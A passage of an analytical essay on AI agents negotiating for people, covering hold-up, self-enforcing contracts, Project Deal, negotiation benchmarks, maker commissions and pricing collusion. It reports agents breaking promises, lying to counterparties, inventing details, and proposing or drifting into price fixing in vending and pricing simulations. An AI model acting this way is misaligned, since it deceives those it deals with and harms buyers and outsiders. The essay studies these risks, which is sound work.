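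Even the binding option protects the seller only if the two sides cannot renegotiate, which could be harder to ensure when agents can rewrite a contract in a second. Suppose the seller adapts the unit and the buyer declines to pay 15. Both would now gain from a sale at any price between 0 and 22, so they would be tempted to write a new contract. The seller needs to rule out that sale in advance, whereas Coase's argument relies on people making every deal that benefits both of them.

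The buyer may also be unwilling to sign, because it gains 7 under the binding option but 9 without a contract. In the experiment, refusing to sign meant no trade, so the buyers signed. In an ordinary market, the seller might have to lower the option price to 12, which would leave the buyer with 10 and the seller with 4, both more than they would get without a contract.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

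*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested whether agents cooperate more when software or a judge enforces their agreements. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two agents cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, but one agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for every chip it has left.

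In the main version, agents cannot exchange chips directly. They can only promise to pay for each other's later steps, and they can break those promises. Six models, mostly from 2025, played against copies of themselves and broke 32 percent of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent and Qwen-3-30B 94 percent, though an agent could also fail to pay because it had run out of chips.

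The agents could negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game began:

- A software contract for squares listed which steps each agent would pay for. The software made the payments automatically, and an agent that could not pay scored zero.
- A contract in ordinary language consisted of the agents' own conversation. Another language model decided at each step whether the agreement covered it.
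- A software contract for points transferred part of an agent's score to the other agent if it reached the far corner.

| Contract | Share of best possible joint score | Games in which both agents finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Software, squares | 89% | 79% |
| Ordinary language, squares | 75% | 57% |
| Software, points | 78% | 62% |

The software contract for squares helped most where agents had to rely on promises. In a version of the game where agents could swap chips immediately, the contract raised the share of games in which both finished from 65 percent to only 71 percent.

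The contracts in ordinary language did worse, but not because of poor enforcement, since the judge made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves. On boards where both agents needed help, each needed the other's help with two steps, but both kinds of contract for squares covered only about 1.3 steps per agent. Agents with software contracts more often made further arrangements to cover the rest, while agents with contracts in ordinary language more often treated the contract as a reason not to. With contracts in ordinary language, both agents finished in only 46 percent of these games, compared with 61 percent without any contract. An incomplete agreement can therefore do harm if it leads the parties to stop bargaining.

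Binding contracts sometimes helped the weaker side more. On boards where only one agent needed help, the software contract for squares raised that agent's average score by 68 percent and made no significant difference to the other's. But contracts for points were often very unequal. On 39 percent of these boards, only one agent was due to receive any points from the other. When GPT-4.1 was in the stronger position, it negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points if the agents could see each other's situation, and 5.1 if they could not.

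More capable agents might write more complete contracts, or use a strong position more aggressively. The software could also monitor every move in the game, which would often be impossible outside it. Software could release money from escrow when a noise meter stays below an agreed level, but it could not verify that a supplier had adapted a machine properly. The hold-up experiment concerned promises like the supplier's, which a court cannot check.

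### Promises from those in power

Krier relies on the state to enforce contracts when reputation and escrow are not enough, but the state also makes promises. *The Political Coase Theorem*, which reports a laboratory experiment, describes a political version of Coase's claim, in which people who face no transaction costs should agree on efficient policies however they share power. As Krier summarises it, the economist Daron Acemoglu objects that rulers cannot credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because no outside authority can enforce a contract against them.

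This can produce hold-up on a much larger scale. Suppose a firm could build a plant for $8 million that would earn $14 million after running costs, and the government promises to take only $2 million in tax. Once the plant exists, the government could take $13 million and the firm would still keep it running, although it would have lost $7 million overall. A firm that expects this will not build the plant, so the government collects nothing.

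The same difficulty can block a reform that would benefit a country overall. If a reform would gain its supporters 100 a year and cost a ruling group 30 a year, the supporters could offer the group 50 a year to accept it. But if the reform also removes the group from power, the group can no longer make them pay. A settlement with AI systems that own property would have the same weakness if those systems later became too strong for people to hold them to it.

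Agent bargaining could also suffer from more ordinary problems, such as rule changes. Under Krier's rule for noise, a bar might build a terrace because it has the right to make noise until 11 p.m. If the council then moves the hour to 9, the bar has to buy back two hours it already had. Krier accepts that constant changes to property rights would destroy the incentive to invest. He suggests that people could pay for stability and agree to leave some rules alone, while noise and parking rules remain open to negotiation. That would protect many investments, but not the bar's terrace, because it depends on a noise rule.

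Krier proposes making agents' negotiations transparent to keep governments honest, arguing that something is harder to steal when its price is on public record. He would also use AI to audit spending, resolve disputes, and detect corruption or industry influence over regulators. These tools could expose a secret bribe, but they would do less against a government that takes property openly and changes the law to allow it. Voters or courts would still need the power to stop that government, and a government that controls the auditing systems could turn them off.

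In the experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem*, giving players more ways to commit themselves led to better outcomes for the group. This held even when some players had more of these opportunities than others, and when players had to redistribute political power to use them. The result is evidence for arrangements that bind rulers, and transparency alone does not bind them.

### Threatening harm for money

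Easier bargaining also makes it easier to threaten people. Schlicht (1996), in *Exploiting the Coase Mechanism*, considers an entrepreneur who has the right to build a smoky factory in a residential district. If the factory would earn him 20 a year and cost the residents 100, they might pay him 60 a year not to build it. He would then make three times what the factory would earn him, even if he never wanted to build one.

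Someone else can do the same with the next empty plot, and with ten such plots the residents could end up paying 600 a year. If living in the district is worth only 500 a year more to them than living elsewhere, they would do better to leave. The payments could therefore drive out the people who value the district most, even though each payment prevents a harmful factory.

Transaction costs offer some protection against people who propose a factory only to be paid not to build it. If drawing up and negotiating the plan costs 70, nobody will do it for a payment of 60. But if an agent can do it for pennies, far more people can afford to make such proposals. Residents could safely ignore a proposed factory if they knew it would lose money, but the entrepreneur's agent has an incentive to make it look profitable, and the residents' agent may have no way to check.

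This objection is almost as old as Coase's article. Medema (2014), in *The World(s) in the Model(s)*, traces it to Stanislaw Wellisz in 1964. Other critics soon added that payments to polluters raise their profits and so attract more polluting firms, even if nobody intends extortion. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who had raised this point in 1965, withdrew it three years later. He reasoned that if bargaining costs nothing, people can negotiate away any long-run inefficiency too. Medema's history of the extortion debate, *'A magnificent business prospect . . .'*, shows that each author's verdict depended on their assumptions. Calabresi's defence is more convincing when the law limits who can acquire the right to pollute.

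Schlicht proposes assigning the rights differently. If the entrepreneur needs the residents' consent, he earns nothing by proposing a factory they do not want, though holdouts could then obstruct a worthwhile project. Krier's developer needs such consent, but Krier's noise rule gives a host the right to make noise until 11 p.m., so anyone with a loudspeaker could announce a party every evening and wait for the neighbours to pay them to cancel it.

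### Commitments that collide

The residents could protect themselves by instructing their agent never to pay for a threat. Suppose the entrepreneur would lose 5 a year by building the factory, so he would rather not carry out the threat. If he learns of the residents' instruction in time, he has no reason to continue with the threat. But he could also have instructed his agent to build unless they pay, with no way to reverse the decision. If both sides commit before learning what the other has done, the factory is built, the entrepreneur loses 5 and the residents lose 100.

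Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even highly capable agents that faithfully serve their principals could end up in conflict. An agent that accepts every offer is easy to exploit, so developers have a reason to build one that rejects unfair offers even when accepting would leave it better off. Agents might also acquire this behaviour by imitating people, or because it succeeded in training. Developers might even race to commit their agents to it before their rivals do.

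Even without threats, the two sides can clash if they have different ideas of fairness. In the earlier dispute, stopping the night shift would cost the owner 100 a week and be worth 160 to the neighbour. The owner's agent might insist on an equal split of the gain and refuse anything below 130. The neighbour's might hold that she should pay little more than his lost earnings, and offer no more than 105. Both agents know the true figures, but if neither can depart from its rule, the noise continues. They could negotiate over which rule to use, but each rule favours one side, so they would face the same disagreement again.

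Threats are also dangerous because one agent may mistake another's real threat for a bluff. Center on Long-Term Risk points to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which two governments came close to nuclear war though both wanted to avoid it. Even more intelligent leaders might not have been safe if they had disagreed about which threats were real. AI systems could disagree in the same way if separate companies train them against different opponents.

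Human experiments offer some indirect evidence. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research in which average offers from Western university students were usually 42 to 48 percent of the sum, while averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. An offer that seems normal in one place might therefore cause offence in another.

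The agents in the hold-up games had no such trouble. Although Opus and Sol come from different companies, sellers accepted offers of almost nothing in game after game. Neither model appears to have been committed to refusing unfair offers. But the agents could not make binding commitments beforehand, and they knew they would never meet again. An agent that expects to deal with the same partner again has more reason to refuse a low offer, to get a better one next time.

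Center on Long-Term Risk thinks developers should address the problem before deploying their systems, while they still do not know which bargaining rule would favour them. They could agree on compatible rules, build one system together, or test their agents against each other in tournaments. Tournaments should work best for small, frequent disputes, such as those over parking or noise, where a failed bargain does little harm and developers can learn from it. They would be a less reliable guide to a rare confrontation between states, or between AI systems powerful enough to ignore the courts.

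## Whether agents serve the people they represent

An agent that keeps its promises and can prove its figures may still get its user a poor deal. It might bargain badly, misjudge what the user wants, or favour the company that made it. Krier expects competition to drive out such agents because people will stop using them. But this only works if people can tell good agents from bad ones. Some of the best evidence on whether they can comes from an office flea market.

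### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Its AI model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the actual goods.

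Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which was real. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned about this only at the end.

Across all four markets, Opus sellers got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers did, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

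These price effects almost cancel when both sides have the better agent. Anthropic estimates that replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides changes the price by only 23 cents. Much of what a user gains from a better agent therefore comes at the other person's expense.

Participants showed little sign of noticing the difference. Anthropic showed them what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets, and asked them to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that neither side had been treated unfairly. Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus agent's results and 11 preferred their Haiku agent's.

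The 17 to 11 split is weak evidence either way. If 65 percent of all users preferred the results they got from Opus, a sample of 28 would reveal it only about three times in ten. The 11 may not have been mistaken, because the agents bought and sold different things in each market, and someone might reasonably care more about getting a particular item than about saving a few dollars. Still, these people could compare four sets of results, while an ordinary user sees only one.

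Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the gap was explained by the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews. Buyers who gave it did not pay less. However, MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents did better in an international competition between AI negotiators, and Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with other research on prompting.

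The participants were volunteers from a single AI company, trading with colleagues they had little reason to cheat. Both models are now old. Anthropic also warns that its price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

### Fifteen thousand negotiations

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) found wider gaps between agents in a larger experiment. Five models from 2025 negotiated over 600 products listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for every product, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent knew its own reservation price but not the other side's. There was a price that suited both sides for only 400 of the products.

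The table covers the 400 worthwhile deals. Each model's score is its average share of the gain in the deals it completed, multiplied by the proportion of deals it completed, so an agent that walks away too often also scores badly.

| Model | Share of possible gain as buyer | Share of possible gain as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 46% |
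| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 55% |

Sellers did better partly because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 used this advantage most aggressively, opening at about three times its cost while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly enough to complete 96 percent of its sales. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, made the fastest concessions as a buyer and got the smallest share of the gain. Its concessions did not lead to more deals either. It completed 86 percent of its purchases, the lowest rate, compared with o3's 98 percent.

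The stakes affected how much a weak agent lost. As a buyer, Flash captured 17 percent of the gain when its reservation price was in the lowest fifth and 30 percent when it was in the highest fifth, where there was usually more room for mistakes. As a buyer, o3 captured between 44 and 50 percent across all fifths.

Newer models differ too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports on 1,440 supply-chain negotiations among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Every negotiation ended in a deal, but Qwen sellers kept only 33.6 percent of the gain against GPT-5.2 buyers and 21 percent against Gemini buyers. A user who checked only whether the agent had closed the deal would have missed how little of the gain it kept.

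A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how well it bargains. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained specifically to negotiate. It captured more than twice as much of the gains as much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 set to reason at length. Someone who chooses the model that writes the best code may end up with a mediocre negotiator.

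### What agents know about their users

Bergemann and colleagues told each agent exactly what a deal was worth to it. Real users rarely provide such a figure, so an agent has to work out what they want. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured how well agents could do this. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then traded on each employee's behalf with the other employees' agents.

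Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with their agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is still a weak basis for trading on someone's behalf, since an agent choosing between two of the books would pick the wrong one about four times in ten.

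The agents traded well with the information they had, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what they did not know about their users. Anthropic then reran each office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions and found, as in Project Deal, that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

A better model may not fix the larger problem, because even a skilled negotiator cannot use a preference that nobody has told it about. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but did not know he had the snowboard. Krier imagines agents that learn about their users over many conversations, which a five-minute chat does not test. Such agents would presumably do better, but they would need much more of their users' time or access to the users'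 private messages.

Competition should correct this kind of mistake better than it corrects bad bargaining. A person who receives a dull book or a second snowboard knows that something went wrong and can complain or try another agent, but someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't know that another agent would have got $65.

### Why people may not switch agents

Prices vary for many reasons, so users learn little from experience about how well their agent bargains. If other factors made prices vary by about $10 from one trade to the next, someone comparing two agents would need roughly 250 trades with each to have a good chance of detecting a $2.50 difference. The average agent in Project Deal's real market took part in about five deals.

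A company that makes thousands of similar purchases could run this comparison, and so could the agent's maker, which sees the results of all its users' deals. A household usually could not. Competition might therefore give companies excellent agents, while households choose theirs by what they can see, such as a friendly manner, quick deals or a low subscription fee. Makers would then have more reason to improve those features than to get an extra $2.45 off the price, and poorer households could least afford the loss.

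People may still be better off using agents, even with losses they don't notice. Someone who pays $2.45 too much may have saved an hour of haggling, and 46 percent of the participants asked said they would pay for a service like Project Deal. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) also found that a leading language agent did as well as or better than trained business-school students in their negotiation exercises. Competition may well keep agents good enough to be worth using, but Krier's argument requires more than that. If bargaining is to settle who bears noise and fumes, people whose agents regularly get them too little compensation will be left living with harm that the payment doesn't make up for.

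### When the maker also profits from the sale

A capable agent whose maker earns money from its deals might serve its user worse than a weak agent, which at least tries to help. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to compete to "design, deploy, and monetize agents", and how those firms make money affects whose interests the agents serve.

The neighbour would pay up to 160 a week for quiet, and the factory owner would accept anything above 100. If the maker of the neighbour's agent receives 5 percent of whatever she pays, it earns 5.50 from a deal at 110 and 7.50 from one at 150. The maker, which trains the agent, therefore gains 2 when she pays 40 more. It earns nothing if she walks away, so it would also prefer an agent that talks her into a deal.

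Other ways of paying an agent's maker also have problems. A fixed subscription gives the maker no reason to raise the price the agent negotiates, but little reason to use computing power to lower it. A share of the savings would reward hard bargaining, but someone has to decide what the user would otherwise have paid. An agent could make its savings look larger by inviting the other side to open with an inflated price.

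A company that supplies agents to both sides could also profit by selling each side an advantage over the other. Suppose it charged $2 per trade to upgrade from the weaker to the stronger model. By Project Deal's estimates, upgrading would gain a seller $2.68 and a buyer $2.45, whatever the other did, so both would pay. The price would then rise by 23 cents, and after paying for the upgrade, the seller would be $1.77 worse off and the buyer $2.23 worse off than if neither had upgraded. This example leaves out any extra deals the better agents might find, and rival suppliers could push the charge down. Anthropic supplied the agents on both sides in Project Deal but did not charge for them.

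Asking users to approve each deal would be a weak safeguard against a biased agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude to carry out a realistic statistical analysis. Anthropic randomly chose which of two options the agent would favour, and the analysts went along with it 86 percent of the time. They would have agreed only about half the time if the agent had had no influence.

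The analysts weren't necessarily wrong, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. But that would also make a commission's influence hard to notice. A user would lose trust in an agent that recommended a terrible flat, but might never suspect one that always chose between two decent flats by picking the one with the higher commission.

### Audits, benchmarks and a public baseline

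Somebody else could make the comparison that users cannot, and benchmarks already do some of this. PieArena ranks agents by their results in negotiations, and Zhu and colleagues also assess how well each agent follows instructions and calculates, how deceptive it is, and what reputation it earns. Publishing such scores would let people choose an agent on something other than its manner.

A single benchmark score could be misleading. Qwen sellers did much worse against Gemini buyers than against GPT-5.2 buyers, so a benchmark has to include the opponents that users' agents will face. Most negotiation benchmarks also give the agent its user's reservation price and involve no commissions, so they can show that an agent bargains well but do not test whether it understands its user or favours its maker.

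An auditor could test loyalty more directly by replaying a sample of past negotiations, keeping each user's instructions and the opposing agent the same and replacing only the user's agent. Anthropic used much the same method when it ran Project Deal's four markets and reran them in Project Swap. To check for a conflict of interest, the auditor could run the same agent with and without a commission at stake and compare its recommendations. Both tests require access to private instructions and a copy of the opposing agent, which companies are unlikely to hand over voluntarily. The commission test could also miss bias built in by training, because the agent might favour its maker's partners in both runs.

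A public body could maintain a simple baseline agent with published rules, and require commercial agents to report how their results compare with it. Users could then judge their own deals. Someone who sold a bike for $38, for example, might learn that the baseline agent would have got $50. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) uses a similar arrangement in a simulated market. It compares nine language models with the same three rivals: the weakest program in its tournament, the strongest hand-designed program, and the strongest program that learned from data. Using the same rivals makes the models' results easier to compare with one another.

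People who do not trust a commercial agent could also use the baseline as a fallback, but it would then need protection from opponents. If its rules were public, an opponent could calculate the lowest offer it would accept and never offer more. Its operator could keep some settings secret or vary them at random, but this would make the baseline harder for outsiders to check. The risk of exploitation matters less if the baseline is used only for comparison, since it then only has to show what a competent agent might have achieved.

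None of these checks requires every user to pay attention. If a few journalists, consumer groups and large customers read the results, makers have a reason to care about them. This would restore much of the competition argument, at least for errors that a test can measure in money. It would help less when an agent misunderstands how much its user values quiet, because the auditor would have only the same instructions as the agent.

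### What an agent owes the other side

Agents that are more loyal to their users can do more harm to the people they bargain with. In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, some negotiations had no price that suited both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. When o3 was the buyer in these negotiations, GPT-4.1 sellers agreed to sell below their own minimum 11.5 percent of the time, while o3 sellers never did.

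Suppose an item is worth 70 to the buyer and the seller needs at least 80 for it. If the buyer's agent pushes the price down to 65, its user gains 5 and the seller loses 15. The buyer's agent has served its user well, but the deal leaves the two users worse off by 10 in total. Coase's argument depends on people turning down deals that hurt them, and a weak agent may accept one for its user.

Bergemann and colleagues strictly instructed the agents not to accept a loss, but relied on the models to obey. The simplest protection would be ordinary software that blocks any price below the seller's stated minimum, however persuasive the buyer is. This would not help sellers who never stated a minimum or whose agent guessed it wrongly.

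What the opposing agent is allowed to do matters to those users. Lawyers face a similar question, since they serve their clients but generally may not lie to the other side. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party.

A natural first rule for bargaining agents would be a ban on lying. The Claude Sonnet 5 seller in the experiment by Erdogan and colleagues would have broken it by falsely saying that an offer was below its cost. Even friendly agents may need such a rule. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog invented details about moving house. These were harmless, but inventing details about a house's condition during a negotiation could do serious harm.

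A second duty might forbid an agent to close a deal when it has good reason to think the other side would be better off refusing. The agent's user would lose something, as in the sale at 65, but if the agent judges correctly, the duty would block only deals in which one side gains and the other loses. A duty to divide the gains fairly would go much further. It would require agents to agree on what is fair, and even agents that share a fairness rule can miss a good deal, as in Xie's model.

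Competition alone is unlikely to produce these duties. Each user benefits when other people's agents are honest but may lose out when their own is, so a company that holds its agents to these duties could lose customers to one that does not. But some people want a considerate agent. One participant in Project Deal asked his agent to be nice because he would be trading with colleagues and did not want them to see him as a haggler. Wearing down a colleague for an extra $2.68 would have served him worse, despite the better price.

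## Whether agents' deals push costs onto outsiders

Two agents that understand their users, bargain honestly and keep their promises can still make a deal that harms someone else. When the factory owner moved his night shift across the river for 10 a week, the noise stopped disturbing his neighbour and began disturbing a household there. Better agents would have made the same deal, only sooner.

Nobody had to ask the household for its consent, because it had no right to quiet. Even a right is of little use if nobody can tell whom to pay, as when fumes from thousands of journeys slightly raise the risk of disease across a whole city. Gradual disempowerment would be similar, since no single decision would cause it. Two firms that agree to bury waste where it will leak in a hundred years also cannot buy consent from the people who will drink the water, because those people do not exist yet.

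### Price fixing as a bargain

Transaction costs obstruct harmful deals as well as useful ones. Competing sellers who form a cartel to keep prices high face the costs Coase listed, because they must find each other, settle terms and check that everyone complies.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms each make a product at a cost of 1. They charge 1.33 if they compete and 2.05 if they set prices together to maximize their combined profit. By the model's formulas, the higher price raises the firms' combined profit by 0.48 a round and costs the buyers 0.66. If the buyers could bargain as a group, they would pay the firms to lower the price, and both sides would gain. But the buyers have no part in the bargain, so the deal that is best for the firms lowers the combined welfare of firms and buyers.

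Competition law generally prohibits agreements among sellers to keep prices high. Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, if each holds its price and expects the others to do the same. This is called tacit collusion, and the law may not cover it.

### High prices without an agreement

This worry predates language models. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point to German petrol stations, which began using pricing software in 2017. Lee recounts that in local markets with only two stations, margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. Fish and colleagues then found that GPT-4 agents also reached high prices without being told to collude. In that study, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), small changes to the prompt made a large difference, and the agents seemed to avoid price cuts partly because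 they expected retaliation.

Lee tested what happens when competitors use different models. Four agents set prices simultaneously for 200 rounds. They could see prices from the previous 20 rounds but could not communicate. Lee instructed each agent to maximise its long-run profit and did not mention undercutting or coordination. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning set as low as possible, and ran each combination 20 times.

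| Sellers | Average price | Share of the extra profit a cartel would earn |
|---|---|---|
| Full competition, in theory | 1.33 | 0% |
| Perfect cartel, in theory | 2.05 | 100% |
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

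The GPT agents earned poor profits because their prices drifted so high that many customers bought nothing, not because they competed. That outcome is worse for buyers than a cartel. Opening prices also mattered. Every Gemini agent started at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, and both groups mostly stopped adjusting their prices after about 30 rounds, often well above the competitive price.

It is less clear that these agents were colluding. A cartel survives because its members punish anyone who undercuts them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such punishment by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a round, and comparing its rival's behavior in the two markets. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices. Others followed fixed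 habits, such as choosing prices that depended on the unit of currency. In a simulated asset market, one small trained model earned as much as a cartel member would, but it traded exactly the same way when it had no rival.

Lee's figures fit this account. After round 30, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents 18 percent. A firm that dropped its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. More capable agents might notice this and compete, which would help buyers, but they might also learn to retaliate. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, copies of the resulting agent could enforce high prices among themselves, but only against large price cuts.

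The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round. Agents moved towards the competitive price when they saw only a summary of their own profits and chose a range of prices to use over many rounds.

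More sellers usually make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices rose by 36 percent with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. But Lee's four Claude agents charged 44 percent more than the competitive price, so a regulator could not rely on the number of sellers alone to judge the risk of collusion.

### Agreements in plain words

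Agents that can talk sometimes propose a cartel outright. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, agents run rival vending machines at one location for a simulated year and can email each other. Their instructions are to run a profitable business, and neither encourage nor prohibit collusion. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 of these emails from 13 models. They classified 12.6 percent as misaligned, mostly because of false claims. About a fifth of the misaligned emails, roughly 70, involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to join several others in charging $2.50 for standard snacks and drinks and $3.00 for water.

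The tendency has changed unevenly from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price fixing in the arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. A few months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that none of those three newer models colluded, although all deceived suppliers. They played only four arena games together, so this is modest evidence that the problem is shrinking.

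AI agents that agree to fix prices may not keep the agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 for a drink that cost all three models $1.50. According to the account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then charged $2.14. Collusion can also fail because the agents are bad at it. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers running on older models colluded more when they could exchange messages, but often earned less.

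Better tools for enforcing promises would help a cartel as much as anyone else. No court would enforce the $2.15 minimum, but each seller could put $500 in escrow, which software would pay to the others if that seller charged less. Undercutting by a cent would then not be worth the penalty. A program can check a posted price far more easily than it can check whether a supplier has adapted a machine properly, so automatic enforcement may suit price fixing better than it suits many useful contracts.

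### The AI Layoff Trap

Firms can also harm outsiders without making any deal. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that firms will replace too many workers with AI because dismissed workers are also customers, mostly of other firms, which therefore lose most of the workers' spending.

Suppose a sector has ten identical firms. A worker there earns 100 a week, and AI can do the same job for 60. A dismissed worker recovers 25 a week from other work or benefits, and so loses 75. Workers spend 80 percent of their income on the sector's products, so each dismissal reduces the sector's sales by 60. The employer saves 40 and bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or 6, so it gains 34 by replacing the worker, whatever the other firms do. But when all ten firms do this, each loses 60 in sales for every 40 it saves, which leaves its owners 20 worse off per job replaced,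 while each dismissed worker is 75 worse off.

A monopolist would bear the whole 60 to save 40, so it would keep the worker. In this example, two firms are enough to change the outcome, because each would bear only 30 to save 40 and so would replace its worker. In the full model, each further job is harder to automate, so firms may stop before replacing everyone, but they still automate more than is good for them as a group.

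Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then ask whether bargaining could help if each worker had an AI agent to negotiate severance pay. Severance makes dismissal more expensive and gives the worker money to spend. But most of the remaining loss of sales falls on rival firms, which have no part in the negotiation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that severance solves the problem only if it replaces all the income the worker loses.

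Their conclusion understates the importance of this exception. A worker with a legal right to keep the job would demand at least 75 to leave, but the firm would pay no more than 40, so the worker would keep it. If AI could instead do the job for 20, the firm could pay the 75 and still gain 5, and the worker would keep spending as before. Bargaining between firms and workers fails in the model largely because workers start without that right.

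Workers without the right could still offer a pay cut. In the example, the firm would rather keep the worker at any wage below about 63 than switch to AI, and the worker would prefer any wage above 25 to dismissal. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that wages could fall far enough to stop automation, but they reject this as a remedy because workers would then earn little more than the machines cost.

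An agreement among all ten firms to hold back from automating would also work, but a partial one would not. Six firms acting together would bear only 36 of the lost sales per job, so they would still automate. Seven would bear 42 and keep their workers, but the other three would automate and benefit from the seven firms' restraint.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the full agreement would fail even if negotiation were free, because every firm would gain by breaking it. This assumes that the agreement is not binding, whereas Coase's argument requires enforceable deals. The model therefore shows that free negotiation is not enough, but it does not show that Coasean bargaining cannot work. They give practical reasons for expecting enforcement to fail, including that firms cannot observe how much their rivals have automated. Yet they want the state to tax automation, and they expect a tax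 authority to be able to measure it from payroll and purchasing records. If agents could exchange certified versions of those records, firms might enforce an agreement with deposits, as a cartel might.

Such an agreement would also affect outsiders, namely customers who earn their living elsewhere. In the basic model, firms produce the same quantity with or without workers, so prices fall when spending falls, and these customers get more for their money. The model's measure of loss omits this benefit because it includes only the incomes of owners and workers. To these customers, an agreement among ten competitors not to cut their costs would look much like price fixing.

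The result also depends on dismissed workers staying poorer. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the same reasoning would imply that firms automate too little. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector, and the problem is smaller if they spend some. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a vulnerability in competitive markets, not as a diagnosis of what is already happening.

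### Organising the people who bear the cost

Krier's idea that agents could organise scattered victims into a coalition gives supporters of agent bargaining a good reply to many of these cases. If a million shoppers each overpaid by a few cents, their agents could pool the evidence and bring one claim.

The coalition needs a legal right to compensation. Without one, it can only offer to pay for the harm to stop, which gives each member a reason to let the others pay. Buyers often have such a right against a cartel that made an explicit agreement, but they have a weaker case against sellers whose agents settled on high prices without one. The rival firms in the layoff model have no case, since no law entitles a firm to its customers' wages.

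Everyone affected also needs a competent agent. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which platforms and sellers learned, without colluding, to exploit the biases of shopping agents, so buyers lost money even though they had agents.

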